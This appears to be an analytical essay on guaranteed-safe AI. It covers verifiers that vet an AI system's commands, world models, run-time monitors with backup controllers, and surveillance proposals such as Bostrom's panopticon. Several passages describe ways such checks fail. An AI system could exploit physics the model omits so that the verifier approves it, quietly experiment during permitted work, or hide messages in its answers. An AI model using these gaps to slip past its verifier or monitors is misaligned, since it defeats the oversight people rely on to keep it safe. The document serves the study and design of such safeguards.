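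Engineers use this method to simulate fluids. Their programs start with a coarse grid, find the places where pressure or speed changes steeply, and divide the cells there. This works for a shock wave because the pressure changes steeply across it even on the coarse grid. A chemistry experiment in a large building may cause no such change in the coarse model, in which case the program wouldn't divide the cells around it.

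In the earlier example, a 100 W instrument runs for a week in a building whose hourly load varies by 2 kW, and the model adds chemical detail when the week's average load is unusually high. If 5 per cent of ordinary buildings set off this trigger by chance, the instrument sets it off 16 per cent of the time. Even a perfect chemical model would then miss 84 per cent of such experiments, because it would not run for them. The monitors could lower the threshold until the instrument set off the trigger 95 per cent of the time, but then 84 per cent of ordinary buildings would also set it off in any given week, and adding detail selectively would save very little computation.

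After the trigger goes off, the model still lacks information about what is on the bench. Many arrangements of chemicals fit the same coarse description, and more computation cannot tell them apart. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge a general version of this problem, noting that even a perfect model of physics cannot settle whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because the answer depends on facts about human cells that do not follow from physical laws. Somebody has to observe those facts or make cautious assumptions about them. In a laboratory, refining the model therefore means sending an inspector or installing a better sensor.

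### Watching everyone

If monitors cannot use a coarse model to decide where to look, they could try looking everywhere. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for this in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilization will at some point become extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction even if they would suffer greatly for it. Bostrom counts as devastation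 anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could not control the materials, because glass, metal and batteries are everywhere. Deterrence would fail too, since he thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred. Governments would have to stop people while they were still preparing.

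Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" for this purpose. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby, and an officer looks at anything suspicious. He doesn't forecast a price, but calculates that at about $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. The total would be about $1.1 trillion a year, which was under 1 per cent of the 2019 world economy at purchasing power parity but slightly over 1 per cent at market exchange rates.

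False alarms could use up that budget. Suppose the software wrongly flagged each person once a week and an officer spent five minutes on each alarm. By this report's own calculation, handling the alarms for 8 billion people would take about 19 million full-time officers. At $58,000 per officer, their pay alone would equal the expected cost of the entire system.

Bostrom's panopticon would record far more of what happens in a laboratory than any meter does. It would have recorded Hahn and Strassmann crystallizing their barium salts, but it would have had no reason to flag them, since radiochemists did this routinely. Bostrom's scenario begins after someone has discovered the dangerous method and word has spread, so the software can be programmed to look for it. He asks whether the preparations would look different from behaviour that nobody wants to prohibit, and for research into undiscovered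 physics they probably would not. The panopticon would therefore be better at stopping people from using a dangerous discovery than at preventing the discovery itself.

Bostrom says he is not giving an overall verdict. He concedes that surveillance could help despots put down rebellions, let an intolerant majority hunt out unpopular beliefs, and make people guarded and conventional if they think everything they say is on the record. A world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticized the plan as a one-size-fits-all antidote. When a reader objected that Bostrom discusses these dangers himself, its author admitted the wording was sloppy and agreed that Bostrom offers only one consideration in favour. Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable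 world hypothesis*, weighed the costs and benefits and concluded that ubiquitous, real-time, worldwide surveillance is not a good idea as things stand.

Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, raises a different objection, that surveillance could create more of the people it is meant to stop. The effect is named after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who is persecuted in China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant share of those who would destroy civilization. The mechanism is plausible, but a novel is not evidence of how common it is.

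Ćirković would rather map the space of possible technologies in advance, find the dangerous ones and leave them alone. With a good map, monitors would know what to look for, which they currently don't. But Ćirković relies on "exploratory engineering", which means working out what is possible under known physics. This could help identify unforeseen consequences of known laws, but it is of little use for undiscovered laws.

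### Checking commands before they take effect

An AI system that acts only through a verifier does not need to be watched in this way, because the verifier receives its commands before they take effect. A request to heat two chemicals together reveals the planned experiment, whatever the building's electricity meter shows. The verifier can then add chemical detail to the model in the right place, or refuse the request.

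The rule for refusing is simple to write down. For each proposed action a, the verifier works out P̄(harm | a), the highest probability of harm in any version of the world that the model allows. It permits the action only if

P̄(harm | a) ≤ ε

where ε is the level of risk that people have agreed to accept. If the model can put no limit on what an action might do, P̄ is 1 and the verifier rejects it.

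In the discussion under the essay by Kolly and Segerie, a reader asked whether the world model would have to contain every "zero-day", meaning every software security flaw that the developers don't yet know about. Another participant replied that it would not, because the verifier would reject any action unless the model could confidently rule out that it exploited such a flaw. Training would also teach the AI system to prefer simple actions that are easy to check. Unmodelled physics is much like a zero-day in the physical world, and the same reply applies if the model can detect when an action falls outside the conditions it models well.

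That condition is the difficult part. A model that omits some effect may calculate, with high confidence, too small a value of P̄ for an action that exploits it, and the verifier would then approve the action. To prevent this, the makers have to deliberately add uncertainty to the model, and the amount they add determines how much the AI system can do.

### How much caution is useful?

Suppose a robot plans to mix a milligram of material in a way nobody has tried. An original calculation gives the most energy the material could release under different assumptions.

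| What the model takes for granted | Most energy from 1 milligram | Equivalent in TNT |
|---|---|---|
| Only that energy is conserved, so all the mass might turn into energy | 9 × 10¹⁰ joules | 21 tonnes |
| Nuclear fission is possible, and every nucleus might be uranium and split | 8 × 10⁷ joules | 20 kilograms |
| Only chemical reactions happen | about 25 joules | 6 milligrams |

Under the last assumption, the robot can go ahead. A one-kilogram book falling 2.5 metres has about 25 joules of energy, so the verifier can rule out a serious explosion without knowing what the reaction is. It would need separate limits for poisons and infectious agents. Under the first assumption, the robot could not safely touch a coarse grain of sand.

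This example shows that a safe experiment can still be informative. The verifier only has to bound the harm, not predict the result, and a chemist can learn a great deal from a reaction that releases at most 25 joules. But the guarantee is useless if the model allows for every conceivable law of physics, because the verifier would then have to forbid every action. The model has to rule out some laws for the verifier to permit useful work.

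Dalrymple and colleagues rule them out by arguing that the best current theories are completely accurate within certain domains, and that quantum gravity, for instance, appears irrelevant to today's AI systems. The safety specification should therefore require that the system never move anything outside those domains. In an online debate, Steve Omohundro, one of the paper's authors, drew on work by the physicist Sean Carroll to argue that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together describe everything in ordinary human experience, at energies below about 10¹¹ electronvolts (eV) per particle and away from places such as black holes and neutron stars. Chemical bonds, by comparison, involve less than 10 eV.

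A limit at 10¹¹ eV would be easy to apply, because the Large Hadron Collider's collisions exceed it more than a hundredfold and almost nothing on an ordinary lab bench comes near it. It would put most of the physics that Kolly and Segerie wanted to leave out of the model off limits, without anyone needing to know what that physics is.

A sceptic in the same debate offered to bet against Omohundro at high odds, predicting that some everyday experience would turn out to depend on physics that nobody yet understands. Another participant defended Omohundro by pointing out that two very different measurements of a basic constant of electromagnetism agree to one part in 10⁸. The sceptic's better argument was that knowing the laws is not always enough to predict their consequences. Physicists who knew only quantum field theory, and had never seen water freeze, could not predict the forms of ice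 that appear under pressure. In practice, scientists base their models of materials on measurements, and choose different approximations for optical fibres, fluids and semiconductors.

These two positions are compatible. Omohundro's claim is a good reason to think that undiscovered fundamental laws will not cause surprising results in ordinary benchtop experiments, though some physicists think they might, which is why experiments like the one with the gold spheres exist. The claim is a much weaker reason to think that a world model can predict what the known laws will do in an unfamiliar arrangement of matter.

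Engineers avoid unfamiliar arrangements. Chip makers, as Omohundro mentions, publish design rules, and a chip that follows them behaves as the simple model predicts. The usual rules for digital circuits require signals to wait for a clock. Thompson's evolved circuit had no clock, so a verifier that enforced the rules would have rejected it, along with almost every random configuration in the search that produced it. The verifier would not have needed a model of the physics that the circuit exploited. This example is the best evidence that restricting actions can work where detection fails.

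### What the restrictions would leave out

Design rules exist for chips because manufacturers spent decades measuring how chips behave. It is much less clear that similar rules could cover most of what people want from advanced AI. One critic, who attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper, finds it laughable to claim that anyone can build a model that is both sound and precise enough to be useful. Another critic, commenting on Kolly and Segerie's essay, doubted that anyone could build and run a provably safe factory that makes robots, and thought an AI system would have to do at least that to be worth having.

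People are particularly hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the model a set of possible behaviours for each person, without probabilities, and requiring the safety proof to hold for all of them. If the set includes everything a person could physically do, the proof must allow for someone leaping in front of a household robot at any moment, and the robot could hardly move. If the set includes only sensible behaviour, the proof does not cover a child who runs into the kitchen.

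Defenders of the approach reply that a sound model need not be exact. A safety proof may need only a model that puts an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature. Defenders think the method suits power grids, supply chains and some research processes, but they don't expect to prove a chatbot safe, because nobody can formally specify harm in open conversation. In biology, they suggest proving that a virus cannot enter human cells by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the cell surface. They admit that this test would also reject some helpful gene therapies.

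Dalrymple and colleagues have a more ambitious answer to the complaint that the world is too complex to model. They argue that if the world is predictable enough for an AI system to carry out complicated plans very reliably, as in the most worrying scenarios, then it must be possible to build a sufficiently accurate model of it. This seems right for a system that plans everything in advance, but less convincing for one that works by trial and error, which can succeed without being able to predict much. They also say that any approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, which is true, though the assumptions can still be false.

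The proof doesn't have to be absolute either. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is safe in the model for n steps is safe in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With hourly steps and ε at one in a million, that bound is 99.98 per cent for a week but only 84 per cent for 20 years. The difference matters because *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, the original proposal, considers letting the top-level plan run for decades. The larger problem with undiscovered physics is that nobody can measure ε.

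### Learning from permitted actions

A verifier that limits the harm an AI system can do does not limit what the system learns. A robot with permission to pour drinks learns how thick the liquids are, and an AI system that balances a power grid sees how the grid responds every time it switches something. That system could run a programme of experiments during its ordinary work by choosing among equally safe actions based on what each would teach it.

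Supporters of guaranteed safe AI have proposed a strict limit on the information an AI system can send to people. If the system must prove that its answer is both correct and the only correct one, it can choose only whether to give the answer or decline. That choice carries at most one bit, which leaves little room for hidden messages. But the proposal does not limit what the system observes.

Limiting observations to the same degree would be impractical. By this report's own calculation, a thermometer that sends one 8-bit reading a minute supplies up to about 80,000 bits in a week, while identifying the correct law among 1,000 equally likely ones takes about ten. Most of the 80,000 bits would be noise or things the system already knew, but nobody could rule out that ten of them were useful. Developers could erase the system's memory between tasks, but it would then also forget things that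 would help it do the job.

Knowledge gained in this way becomes dangerous when the system acts on it, and every action still has to pass the verifier. So the by-products matter less than they seem to, provided that the rules keep the system where the model is sound. Rules that only forbid actions that look harmful in the model give no protection, because an action that exploits an effect the model leaves out may look harmless.

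Defenders of guaranteed safe AI also say it is not meant for systems capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. Other systems would need experiments to discover new physics, and the verifier can control those experiments. It is not obvious how developers would know that a system had become too capable.

### Checking the model while the system runs

Since the model may be wrong, Dalrymple and colleagues want operators to keep comparing it with observations. If the two disagree, the operators switch off the AI system or hand control to a simpler backup. A self-driving car needs the backup because switching off its controller on a motorway would be dangerous. Ammann, in ARIA's 2026 thesis, describes a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate that covers the behaviour of all three together.

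One version of this design makes the proof much easier. The main controller can be a black box, because the verifier doesn't have to predict its long-term behavior. The verifier checks only whether the backup could still bring the system to safety after the next step or two. If it couldn't, the backup takes over at once.

The critic who called sound models risible approves of run-time monitoring but says it contradicts the guarantee, since a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. This objection works against a promise of complete safety but not against a proof that holds relative to a model, because the proof assumes the model is right and the monitor tests that assumption.

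A run-time monitor has a great advantage over someone watching a building from outside because it has a record of what the AI system has just done. It can use that record to predict when and where a response should occur and how large it should be. Suppose a thermometer in a reaction vessel has random noise of 0.1 degrees, takes one independent reading a second, and may cause only about one false alarm a year. By this report's own calculation, the monitor will catch an unexplained rise of 0.7 degrees within a single reading 95 per cent of the time. If it averages each minute's readings, it will catch a steady rise of 0.08 degrees, whereas a building's electricity meter would register neither rise.

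The monitor can help only if an unmodelled effect develops slowly enough for someone to respond. An effect that does its damage in a millisecond is over before the next reading. The backup controller may also fail, because its safety proof depends on a model, and the alarm has just shown that a model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues reduce this risk in their example of a self-driving car by giving the backup fewer safety requirements and a model that assumes less about the surroundings. For a laboratory, the equivalent might be a backup that can only cut the power and close the valves. The engineers would have to show in advance that these actions are safe during every experiment the robot may run.

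### People and AI systems outside the channel

The argument from experiments covered anyone who might exploit missing physics, but a verifier does not restrain people, or AI systems whose owners never connected them to it. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that technical solutions are not enough unless people adopt them everywhere. Omohundro says that the arrangements he favours would require all AI systems to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he expects the period before that exists to be the most dangerous. Ammann judges that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, which makes limited coverage the most serious of the objections.

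Part of the reply is to build the check into the equipment. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This limit would apply to people as well as AI systems. Omohundro goes further and would have the machine make only sequences that a biosafety board has approved. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could provide DNA synthesis as a service, so that nobody else needs to own a synthesizer. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose AI chips that work only in a specified place, expire after a set time or respond to a remote switch.

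A list of approved uses can protect against unknown dangers as well as known ones, because anything new is off the list. But it also stops new research until somebody approves it. That may be acceptable for DNA synthesizers, which are specialized machines, but it would be much harder to accept for lasers, furnaces and microscopes, whose owners bought them to do things nobody had done before. Instruments already in laboratories would also keep working unchecked for years.

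Omohundro also suggests sensors that provably transmit nothing unless they observe a specified situation, so that rival countries could accept them in sensitive places. These would answer some of the objections to Bostrom's panopticon, since no officer would watch people's ordinary lives. But somebody has to specify the situation in advance, and nobody can do that for undiscovered physics.
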